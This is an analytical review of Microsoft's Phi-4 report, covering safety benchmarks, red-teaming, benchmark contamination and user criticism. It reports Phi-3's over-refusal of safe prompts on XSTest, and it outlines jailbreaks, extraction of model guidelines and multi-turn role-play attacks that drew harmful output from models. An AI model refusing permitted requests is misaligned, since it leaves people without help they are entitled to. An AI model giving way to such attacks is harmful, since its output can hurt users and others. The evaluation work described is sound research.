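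Phi-4's jailbreak rate was about a third lower than the next best model's, but the rate is hard to interpret because it combines seven topics, including violence against real people, popular conspiracy theories, and leaking 100 words of the model's guidelines. When Magooda and colleagues tried their framework on three unnamed models, attempts to extract guidelines succeeded more than half the time, compared with about 4% for illegal persuasion and 1% for adult content. If Phi-4's results varied as much by topic, its lower average could mostly reflect better protection of its guidelines, which matters much less than refusing to help with violence.

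Phi-4 had the highest defect rate of the eight models for continuing harmful content, a category that covers hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Its rate was 3.6 times that of the 14B Phi-3 and 12 times that of the 7B version. It was also higher than the 0.029 that Haider and colleagues had measured for Phi-2, which refused almost nothing in another of their tests. Abdin and colleagues do not discuss this result. They write that their safety work mitigated problems such as inappropriate content "across all dimensions". That may be true compared with a model without safety training, but Phi-4 did worse than Phi-3 on this measure.

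Abdin and colleagues give neither sample sizes nor margins of error, so it is unclear whether the difference is due to chance. A score of 0.003 requires at least about 290 samples. If every model had 290, Phi-4 would have had about 10 defects and the 14B Phi-3 about 3, a difference that might be due to chance. With 1,000 samples each, the counts would be 36 and 10, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

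### Problems with the comparison

Most of the scores for the other models appear to be several months older than Phi-4's. Haider and colleagues had published a table for the same five categories in July 2024. For five of the seven comparison models, every defect rate in the Phi-4 report is identical to the one in that table, to three decimal places. The grounding scores match too, once one subtracts the older "ungroundedness" scores from 5. A fresh run of simulated conversations would almost certainly have produced slightly different numbers. (The conversion also suggests that the grounding scale really runs from 1 to 5, as in the framework paper, and not from 0.)

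The reused scores may come from a different test setup. Haider and colleagues name GPT-4 as the grader, and the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) names GPT-4 as the simulated user, whereas Abdin and colleagues name GPT-4o for both roles. If these descriptions are accurate, Phi-4 was tested with a different simulated user and grader from most of its competitors, so small gaps between the models' scores mean little. The change could also have contributed to Phi-4's bad score on continuing harmful content, but a generally stricter grader would not fully explain that score, because Phi-4 did well in the other three categories that measure harm.

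The outside models were also weak comparisons. They had 7 or 8 billion parameters, about half as many as Phi-4, and the first version of Mistral 7B had refused only 4% of the inappropriate prompts in a test by Haider and colleagues. Microsoft used much newer models, such as Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.3, when it compared capability scores. It also had RAI scores for a model closer in size to Phi-4, the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo, which Haider and colleagues had tested alongside Phi-3.5. Mistral-Nemo did far worse than Phi-4 on third-party content (0.599) and jailbreaks (0.174), but better on continuing harmful content (0.025). Including it would have made Phi-4's strengths more convincing while still showing its weakness on continuing harmful content.

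GPT-4o had also helped train Phi-4, including on safety, so Phi-4 may have learned to give harmful answers that GPT-4o fails to flag. The older models came out before GPT-4o and had no such training. Using a different grader, or having people check a sample of the conversations, would have helped show whether this affected the results.

The benchmark also does not show whether Phi-4 refuses too many harmless requests. A model can get a low defect rate by refusing these along with harmful ones. Haider and colleagues had measured this for Phi-3 with XSTest, a public set of 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. The 14B Phi-3 refused 79% of the unsafe prompts and 12.4% of the safe ones, while Llama 3 8B refused 81.5% and only 2.4%. The Phi-4 report includes no such result. In the model card, Microsoft Research mentions "multiple open-source safety benchmarks" but does not name them or give scores.

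When Microsoft released Phi-4-reasoning in 2025, it also ran the original Phi-4 on ToxiGen for comparison. ToxiGen tests whether a model can tell toxic statements about groups of people from neutral ones. Phi-4 classified 90.0% of the neutral statements correctly but only 72.6% of the toxic ones. These results are useful to someone who wants to use Phi-4 as a content filter, but they don't measure whether it declines to write hateful text.

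Microsoft's safety figures for a more recent model in the Phi-4 family are less detailed. The *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026) gives defect rates of 1.4% for text prompts and 4.5% for images. Because the text figure is an overall rate, a weakness in a single category would be hard to spot.

### Two weeks with the red team

AIRT tested Phi-4 both as an ordinary user might and as someone trying to defeat its safety training might, in single exchanges and longer conversations. The adversarial tests included known jailbreaks, disguised requests and attacks spread over several turns. Abdin and colleagues report that Phi-4 behaved much like the Phi-3 models and "showed strong defenses" against the adversarial techniques. AIRT also used an algorithm to generate adversarial text against the 14B Phi-3 and found that the text did not work on Phi-4. This is only partly reassuring,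 because Phi-4's weights are public, which lets attackers optimize text against Phi-4 itself, and Abdin and colleagues give no result for such text.

Abdin and colleagues call AIRT "an independent group", and the model card has similar wording, but AIRT is part of Microsoft. Haider and colleagues state more precisely that, for Phi-3, AIRT worked independently of the team that did the safety training. This separation is valuable because the testers are not evaluating their own work, but it is not equivalent to an outside audit, because the testers and developers have the same employer.

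In AIRT's own account, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) write that the team only identifies risks and leaves the fixes to product teams. They also distinguish red teaming from benchmarking. A benchmark makes it easy to compare models on known harms, while red teamers look for new harms and for problems that depend on how people will use a system. It would therefore be unfair to expect AIRT's two weeks of red teaming to produce a ranking of models. However, Abdin and colleagues don't say what the "several risky behaviors" were, how often they occurred or whether AIRT tested the model again after the fixes, and readers need this information.

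Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts it on purpose. Abdin and colleagues mention the risky behaviors before the adversarial tests, which may mean that ordinary use was enough to cause those behaviors, but the wording doesn't make this clear.

Microsoft had disclosed more about Phi-3. According to *PyRIT* (2024), a paper about AIRT's testing software, the team spent six weeks preparing prompts and testing candidates for that release, using more than a thousand prompts across 15 categories of harm. The longer schedule is understandable because it covered several models, including some that could read images. But AIRT also ran the same tests on competing models, and Microsoft published a chart of harmful response rates before and after the fixes. The red-teaming process itself would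 not have prevented Microsoft from doing the same for Phi-4.

Abdin and colleagues also report no safety results by language for Phi-4. For Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, developers have better evidence about the older Phi-3.5, which fluent speakers tested in those languages with English as the baseline. The testers found that its refusals were similar in all four languages, and that role-play over several turns could get it to produce harmful content in each.

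### No tests for dangerous capabilities

The benchmark and the red-team exercise mainly measured whether Phi-4 would produce harmful content. Abdin and colleagues report no tests of whether it is capable of giving serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or of carrying out long tasks on its own. AIRT's categories for Phi-3 had included weapons of mass destruction and cybersecurity, and the team may have used them again for Phi-4, but such prompts mostly test whether a model refuses. Ability matters more for an open model than for one behind a company's filters, because users can alter the weights and Microsoft cannot take them back.

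One defense of the omission is that Phi-4 is small. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that a small model probably has only rudimentary knowledge of such subjects and may not need testing for them. Phi-4's poor recall of facts supports this. Phi-4 was also an unpromising basis for an autonomous agent because it had trouble with detailed instructions and could handle only 16,000 tokens at a time.

Parameter count is only a rough guide to ability, and Phi-4's main selling point was that it performed better than its size would suggest. It beat GPT-4o by 5.5 points on the science questions of GPQA. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, gives Phi-4 the same score as the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and ranks it seventh of the 85 models it tracked at the time of release. These benchmarks do not measure whether a model can help someone in a laboratory, but Phi-4's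 results mean that its small size is not an adequate reason to skip testing for that.

A better defense is that Phi-4 added little to what people could already download. Haider and colleagues made this argument for Phi-3, writing that larger models and other open information were already available. The argument is fairly strong for Phi-4, because Llama 3.3 and the largest Qwen 2.5 model had open weights and scored much higher on SimpleQA, the test of obscure facts. Anyone looking for dangerous knowledge had better options, so the missing tests probably made little practical difference in 2024. Even so, Microsoft should have explained its reasoning, preferably with a few supporting scores, because readers cannot tell whether the company judged the risk to be low or did not consider it.

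### Outside tests of related models

MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks, runs a safety test that would be a good way to check Microsoft's results. *AILuminate* (2025) describes it as the first AI-safety benchmark developed through an open process with participants from many fields. The test sends a model single prompts on 12 kinds of hazard, including weapons of mass destruction, and specialized evaluator models decide which replies break the rules. The grade depends on how the number of violations compares with a reference based on the two best open models below 15 billion parameters.

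The English results of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* cover 15 systems, including two versions of Phi-3.5 but not Phi-4. The larger version received "Very Good", which means less than half as many violations as the reference, and the mini version received "Good", which means roughly the same number. MLCommons also gave the mini version "Good" in French, this time without external filters. MLCommons warns that a good grade means only that the test found no critical weakness, not that the model is safe.

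*SafetyFlow* (2025), an academic benchmark, tested the smaller Phi-4-mini, which Microsoft released in February 2025. Phi-4-mini gave harmful replies to 5.23% of prompts, the second-lowest rate in the ranking, compared with 10.35% for Qwen3-14B and 17.09% for Llama 3.3 70B. Its worst category was bias, at 9.01%.

These results suggest that Microsoft's safety training generally works on tests the company did not design. They are weak evidence about Phi-4 itself, which was trained on different data from the related models. Phi-3.5 is an especially poor guide to whether Phi-4 will continue harmful content. On Microsoft's own benchmark for this, the two Phi-3.5 versions had defect rates of 0.006 and 0.004, compared with 0.036 for Phi-4.

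## How the report guarded against contamination and what outsiders found

Microsoft's case for Phi-4 rests mainly on benchmark scores, which people had reason to distrust after earlier Phi models. Critics suspected those models of overfitting, meaning that they did better on well-known benchmarks than on comparable new questions.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested this directly. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8k, a popular set of grade-school math problems. Human solvers found the two sets about equally hard. The leading models of the time also scored about the same on both, but the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size:

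| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 32.4 | 27.4 | 5.1 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 |
| Phi-3 mini (4K / 128K versions) | 78.8 / 75.7 | 74.8 / 74.6 | 4.0 / 1.1 |
| Phi-3 medium (4K / 128K versions) | 87.4 / 86.9 | 85.4 / 82.5 | 2.0 / 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 |

The two smallest Phi-3 gaps could easily be chance. Phi-2 had the largest gap in the family but still solved half of the new problems, nearly as many as a Llama 2 model 25 times its size. Overfitting had inflated these scores by a few points, but most of the ability was real.

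Leaked test questions are only one possible cause. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also collect training data that resembles a benchmark, or choose between versions of a model by their benchmark scores.

Synthetic data makes leaked test questions harder to find. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) point out that Phi-1's developers had found synthetic training examples that closely resembled HumanEval problems but shared too little wording for a text-matching filter to catch. Yang and colleagues also trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on reworded questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Its score rose from 54.8 to 85.9, about GPT-4's level, and the standard filter detected none of the reworded questions.

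### The decontamination filter

Abdin and colleagues write that they improved decontamination for Phi-4 "to ensure no unfair influence on evaluation results". Their filter compares each training text with 20 benchmarks:

1. List every run of 13 consecutive words in the text. If any run also appears in a benchmark, the text is contaminated, unless the run is on a list of allowed phrases. The list covers common wording, such as the true-or-false answer options that many exam questions share.
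2. If there is no such match, list every run of seven words. For each test question, divide the number of shared runs by the number of runs in the training text or in the question, whichever is smaller.
3. Take the highest ratio. The text is contaminated if the ratio reaches an upper threshold, partially contaminated if it only exceeds a lower one, and otherwise clean.

Dividing by the smaller number means that a short test question buried in a long web page still produces a high ratio.

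Abdin and colleagues give an example about oarsmen. The test question asks for the weight of a new man who replaces a 53 kg man in a crew of 10 and raises the average weight by 1.8 kg. The answer is 53 + 10 × 1.8 = 71 kg. The training text, from a public collection of math problems, asks for the number of oarsmen instead, but it includes the new man's weight of 71 kg, which is the answer to the test question.

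The two texts share a stretch of 21 words, counting "1.8" as two words, as the filter does. It contains several 13-word runs, so the first step already catches the text. It also contains 15 of the 38 seven-word runs, a ratio of 0.39. Abdin and colleagues don't publish either threshold, so readers can't tell whether 0.39 would have been enough without the longer match. They also don't explain what happened to partially contaminated texts.

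Suppose a model had rewritten the test question as "A rower of 53 kg makes way for a newcomer, and the mean weight of the ten people aboard rises by 1.8 kg. How heavy is the newcomer?" This is the same problem, but it shares no run of seven words with the original, so the ratio is 0 and the filter passes it as clean.

Later in the report, Abdin and colleagues concede that such methods can miss rephrased questions, which leaves "some uncertainty about the true extent of generalization". This claim is weaker but more accurate than the promise of no unfair influence. More than half of Phi-4's pretraining tokens came from synthetic text or web rewrites, so rephrasing was a routine part of making the data. Checking material before a model rewrites it would help. They write that they decontaminated all the questions and solutions they collected, but they don't make clear whether they also checked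 the web pages, books and code used as seeds.

Yang and colleagues had already proposed a better filter, which retrieves the training texts closest in meaning to each test question and uses a strong language model to check whether any of them rewords the question. Abdin and colleagues do not report trying it.

The list of 20 benchmarks also leaves out several that appear in Phi-4's results, including MGSM, DROP, SimpleQA and IFEval. MGSM consists of GSM8k problems translated into other languages, so a filter that matches English words cannot recognize them. The other three omissions are less worrying because Phi-4 did badly on those benchmarks.

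### A test on new questions

Abdin and colleagues call fresh data the surest guard against overfitting. Their best evidence is a test of Phi-4 on the November 2024 AMC 10 and AMC 12, two math contests for American high school students. The questions appeared on or after 6 November, after Phi-4's training data was complete. The contests consisted of four exams of 25 questions each, with 78 different questions in all. A correct answer earned 6 points, a blank 1.5 and a wrong answer nothing, so the maximum on each exam was 150.

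Phi-4 averaged 91.8 points out of 150, just ahead of Gemini Pro 1.5, a much larger Google model, which averaged 89.8. Some press reports wrongly gave these scores as percentages. Phi-4 earned about 61% of the available points, equivalent to roughly 15 correct answers on a 25-question test.

The lead over Gemini is a third of a question per paper, and another year's contests could easily have reversed it. QwQ, an open 32-billion-parameter model that writes out long chains of reasoning, scored higher than Phi-4, with an average of 124.5. Abdin and colleagues leave it out of their chart because it used four times as many tokens and cost about ten times as much to run. That is a fair reason to put QwQ in a separate category, but Phi-4's lead over "much larger frontier models" holds only among models that did not reason at such length.

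Abdin and colleagues disclose in a footnote that they ran the test on three candidate models, all of which averaged above 89. They chose the final one on other grounds, before measuring its score but after seeing the scores of the other two. The choice could have changed the result by only a few points, which might affect which model came first but not whether Phi-4 did well for its size. The number of runs is also unclear, because the chart's caption refers to 100 runs while the appendix describes 10 answers per question. The average should be much the same either way, but with 10 answers the margin of error would be about three times as wide.

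The team also used GPT-4o to extract the final answers, because every model often failed to put its answer in a box as instructed. This probably helped Phi-4, which had trouble with formatting, but the team used the same method for all the models.

The test is good evidence that Phi-4 had not simply memorized MATH, the benchmark of competition problems. MATH draws on older contests in the same series (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025, *MATH-Perturb*), so the new contest papers tested the same skills with questions that Phi-4 could not have seen. But a model trained heavily on contest problems may do well on next year's contest and still struggle with other mathematics, and its score does not measure contamination in science, law or history questions.

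For science, Abdin and colleagues rely on GPQA, a benchmark of original questions that were not on the web when they were written. That protection weakens after publication, and GPQA came out in 2023, while Microsoft collected data for Phi-4 until June 2024.

### The main scores and PhiBench

These are Phi-4's main results from late 2024, with the models that Microsoft chose for comparison:

| Benchmark | Phi-4 | Phi-3 14B | Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
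|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 84.8 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 81.8 | 86.3 | 88.1 |
| GPQA | 56.1 | 31.2 | 42.9 | 40.9 | 49.1 | 50.6 |
| MATH | 80.4 | 44.6 | 75.6 | 73.0 | 66.3 | 74.6 |
| HumanEval | 82.6 | 67.8 | 72.1 | 86.2 | 78.9 | 90.6 |
| SimpleQA | 3.0 | 7.6 | 5.4 | 9.9 | 20.9 | 39.4 |
| DROP | 75.5 | 68.3 | 85.5 | 79.3 | 90.2 | 80.9 |
| IFEval | 63.0 | 57.9 | 78.7 | 80.0 | 89.3 | 84.8 |
| PhiBench | 56.2 | 43.9 | 49.8 | 58.7 | 57.1 | 72.4 |

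On GPQA and MATH, Phi-4 beat GPT-4o, which had helped to write its training data. Abdin and colleagues take this as evidence that their methods do more than copy a teacher model. They also write that Phi-4 is better at coding than any other open model they tested, but this ranking depends on the test setup. Meta reports a HumanEval score of 88 for Llama 3.3, above Phi-4's 82.6. Abdin and colleagues mention this in a footnote and suggest that Llama lost points because of the strict formatting rules in their setup. On MATH, Phi-4 still scores higher than the 77 that Meta reports for Llama 3.3.

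PhiBench is the team's private benchmark. The researchers wrote the questions themselves and checked that they were not in the pretraining data. The tasks include debugging code, explaining code, and finding errors in mathematical proofs. A language model grades the open-ended answers using detailed notes for each task.

Keeping the questions private protects against leaks but not against the other causes of overfitting that Zhang and colleagues describe. The team used PhiBench to choose data mixtures and training settings and to find weaknesses, so the test partly shaped Phi-4. Phi-4 still scored slightly below GPT-4o-mini and 16 points below GPT-4o, although this use of the test should have helped its score and it had beaten both models on GPQA and MATH. PhiBench covers a wider range of tasks, so its result is probably a better guide to how Phi-4 compared with GPT-4o in everyday technical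 work. The result is also more believable because it is unflattering, although outsiders cannot inspect the questions.

### New versions of old benchmarks

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) offer a check on the MMLU score in *MMLU-CF*. They also work at Microsoft Research, so their test is not fully independent. They gathered multiple-choice questions from more than 1,000 web domains, reworded them and shuffled the answers. In about half of the questions, they also replaced one option with "None of the other choices". They keep the 10,000 test questions private.

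| Model | MMLU | MMLU-CF | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 84.8 | 67.8 | 17.0 |
| Phi-3 14B | 77.9 | 64.2 | 13.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 79.9 | 66.4 | 13.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.8 | 65.5 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.3 | 68.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 73.4 | 14.6 |

Most of the drop occurred because the new questions are harder, not because of contamination. GPT-4o scored only 79.8 on them before any rewording, and rewording and shuffling together lowered its score by less than two points. Phi-4's lead over Qwen 2.5 14B shrank from 4.9 points to 1.4, and its lead over Phi-3 from 6.9 to 3.6, so some of its advantage on MMLU seems to be specific to MMLU. But Llama 3.3's score fell slightly more than Phi-4's, and Phi-4 still outscored every other model of its size or smaller in the ranking.

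The comparison is rough because the old MMLU scores for Phi-4 and four other models in the table are identical to those Abdin and colleagues published. Zhao and colleagues may have copied them, in which case part of each drop could come from a change in how the testers prompted the models.

Altered math problems would be another good check, but the closest available result is for a different model, Phi-3.5-mini. Huang and colleagues took 279 of the hardest MATH problems and made two versions of each, one that the original method still solves and one that needs a harder method. Phi-3.5-mini scored 26.2% on the originals, 28.7% on the easy changes and 14.3% on the hard ones. If it had memorized answers, the easy changes should have lowered its score, but they did not. All 18 models in the study did worse on the hard changes.

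Epoch AI's index, on which Phi-4 matched GPT-4o, cannot settle the question, because it inherits any contamination in the benchmarks it combines.

### What Phi-4 knows

Microsoft's experiments with synthetic data help explain the most common complaint about Phi-4, that it had too little knowledge. In one experiment, the team trained pairs of models on the same number of tokens. For one model in each pair, they made 4 passes over the synthetic data and used fresh web text for the rest of the training. For the other, they made 12 passes and used less web text. The second model scored higher on MMLU.

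Abdin and colleagues report no overfitting from the repetition, meaning that the extra passes did not lower the MMLU score. The score would have fallen if the model were memorizing its training data at the expense of new questions. The experiment can't rule out contamination, because repeating synthetic data that contained reworded MMLU questions would raise the score too.

Repeating synthetic data did not replace the web as a source of facts. Making web rewrites half of the all-synthetic mixture reduced the drop in TriviaQA score from 14.8 points to 7.7 but did not eliminate it. Abdin and colleagues also found that models trained only on synthetic data made up more facts.

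Supporters of Phi-4 thought its gains in reasoning outweighed its weaknesses elsewhere. Chris McKay of Maginative wrote that the model surpassed even frontier models in math reasoning, and presented Microsoft's data and training methods as the breakthrough. The test results support this view. Phi-4 is no bigger than its predecessor, yet it scored 80.4 on MATH, up from 44.6, and did well on a contest it could not have seen in training. The newsletter Data Phoenix was more reserved, noting that the gains in reasoning seemed to have weakened reading comprehension, factual recall and instruction following.

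The most detailed criticism comes from a Hugging Face user, phil111, in *I Don't Understand This Model*. Phil111 could not reconcile an MMLU score of 84.8 with a SimpleQA score of 3.0, and argued that Microsoft had filtered out most of the popular knowledge to make room for subjects that MMLU covers. On this view, multiple-choice tests hide the loss because a model can recognize an answer that it could not recall unaided. Phil111 also ran a private quiz on well-known films, music, sports and similar topics, and reported that Phi-4 did worse than Llama 3.2 3B, a model about a fifth of its size.

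This is one user's opinion, and the quiz is not public. When another user asked for examples of Phi-4's bad stories, phil111 described a few mistakes and suggested that readers try the model themselves.

Others in the thread disagreed. One had used Phi-4 for days, found it excellent, and thought it made no sense to treat a language model as an encyclopedia. Another, noneUsername, argued that nobody should want a small model to memorize the result of a 1906 by-election, the kind of fact SimpleQA tests. But noneUsername shared the worry about overfitting to MMLU and wanted Phi-4 to know more popular culture. Phil111 conceded that Phi-4 does what it was designed to do "very well".

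Microsoft says refusal training lowered Phi-4's SimpleQA score. Abdin and colleagues write that before post-training, Phi-4 scored higher than Qwen 2.5 14B's 5.4. The drop from Phi-3's 7.6 to Phi-4's 3.0 is therefore poor evidence that Phi-4 lost knowledge. TriviaQA is a fairer comparison because the team ran it before any refusal training, and Phi-4 scored only 0.7 to 1.5 points below Phi-3 on that test.

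The answer addresses only part of the complaint. Phi-4 improved greatly on academic tests while its general knowledge stayed the same, so the imbalance that phil111 noticed is real. Phil111 also never saw Phi-4 say it didn't know something, even though it had refusal training. Perhaps the model learned to refuse obscure trivia but not, for example, requests for stories about real people.

"Overfit" is a confusing word for this imbalance. A model that studied biology and law textbooks would do better on MMLU than on film trivia even if it had never seen a test question. It would be a specialist, and its MMLU score would be valid but a poor guide to its knowledge of other subjects. In frappuccino's thread *SimpleQA score*, another critic of Phi-4's narrow knowledge credited Microsoft with integrity for publishing the 3.0 at all.

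### Instruction following and the faulty template

Microsoft accepts the criticism of Phi-4's instruction following, and Abdin and colleagues are confident that targeted synthetic data could greatly improve it. Users' complaints went beyond formatting, with Phil111 describing answers that had little to do with the prompt, including some in unrequested JSON, a data format for software.

However, one very low score was misleading. Phi-4 scored only about 6 on IFEval on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, but 63.0 in Microsoft's own test. Even phil111 thought something had gone wrong with the evaluation.

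The likely cause was a set of bugs in the files that Microsoft released with the weights. One was in the chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins. Unsloth, which makes tools for fine-tuning models, found that the template always opened a new turn for the assistant, even when the software had not requested one. Another bug could cause a fine-tuned model to never stop writing. In *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth*, Willison recognized the problem from stray end-of-turn markers in Phi-4's replies. Unsloth reported that its corrected version matched or beat Microsoft's on the leaderboard.

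Microsoft adopted the changes. In gugarosa's *Suggested tokenizer changes by Unsloth.ai*, the company's staff thanked Unsloth and described running extra tests to make sure the model lost no ability. A user complained in *Request to fix bugs quicker next time* that this had taken almost a month and that many people had by then downloaded a faulty copy they would probably never update.

The repair seems to have caused a new fault. It reduced the number of stop tokens, which end generation, from two to one. A later proposal in the model's repository would have Microsoft restore the second, because without it Phi-4 can give a correct answer and then keep generating.
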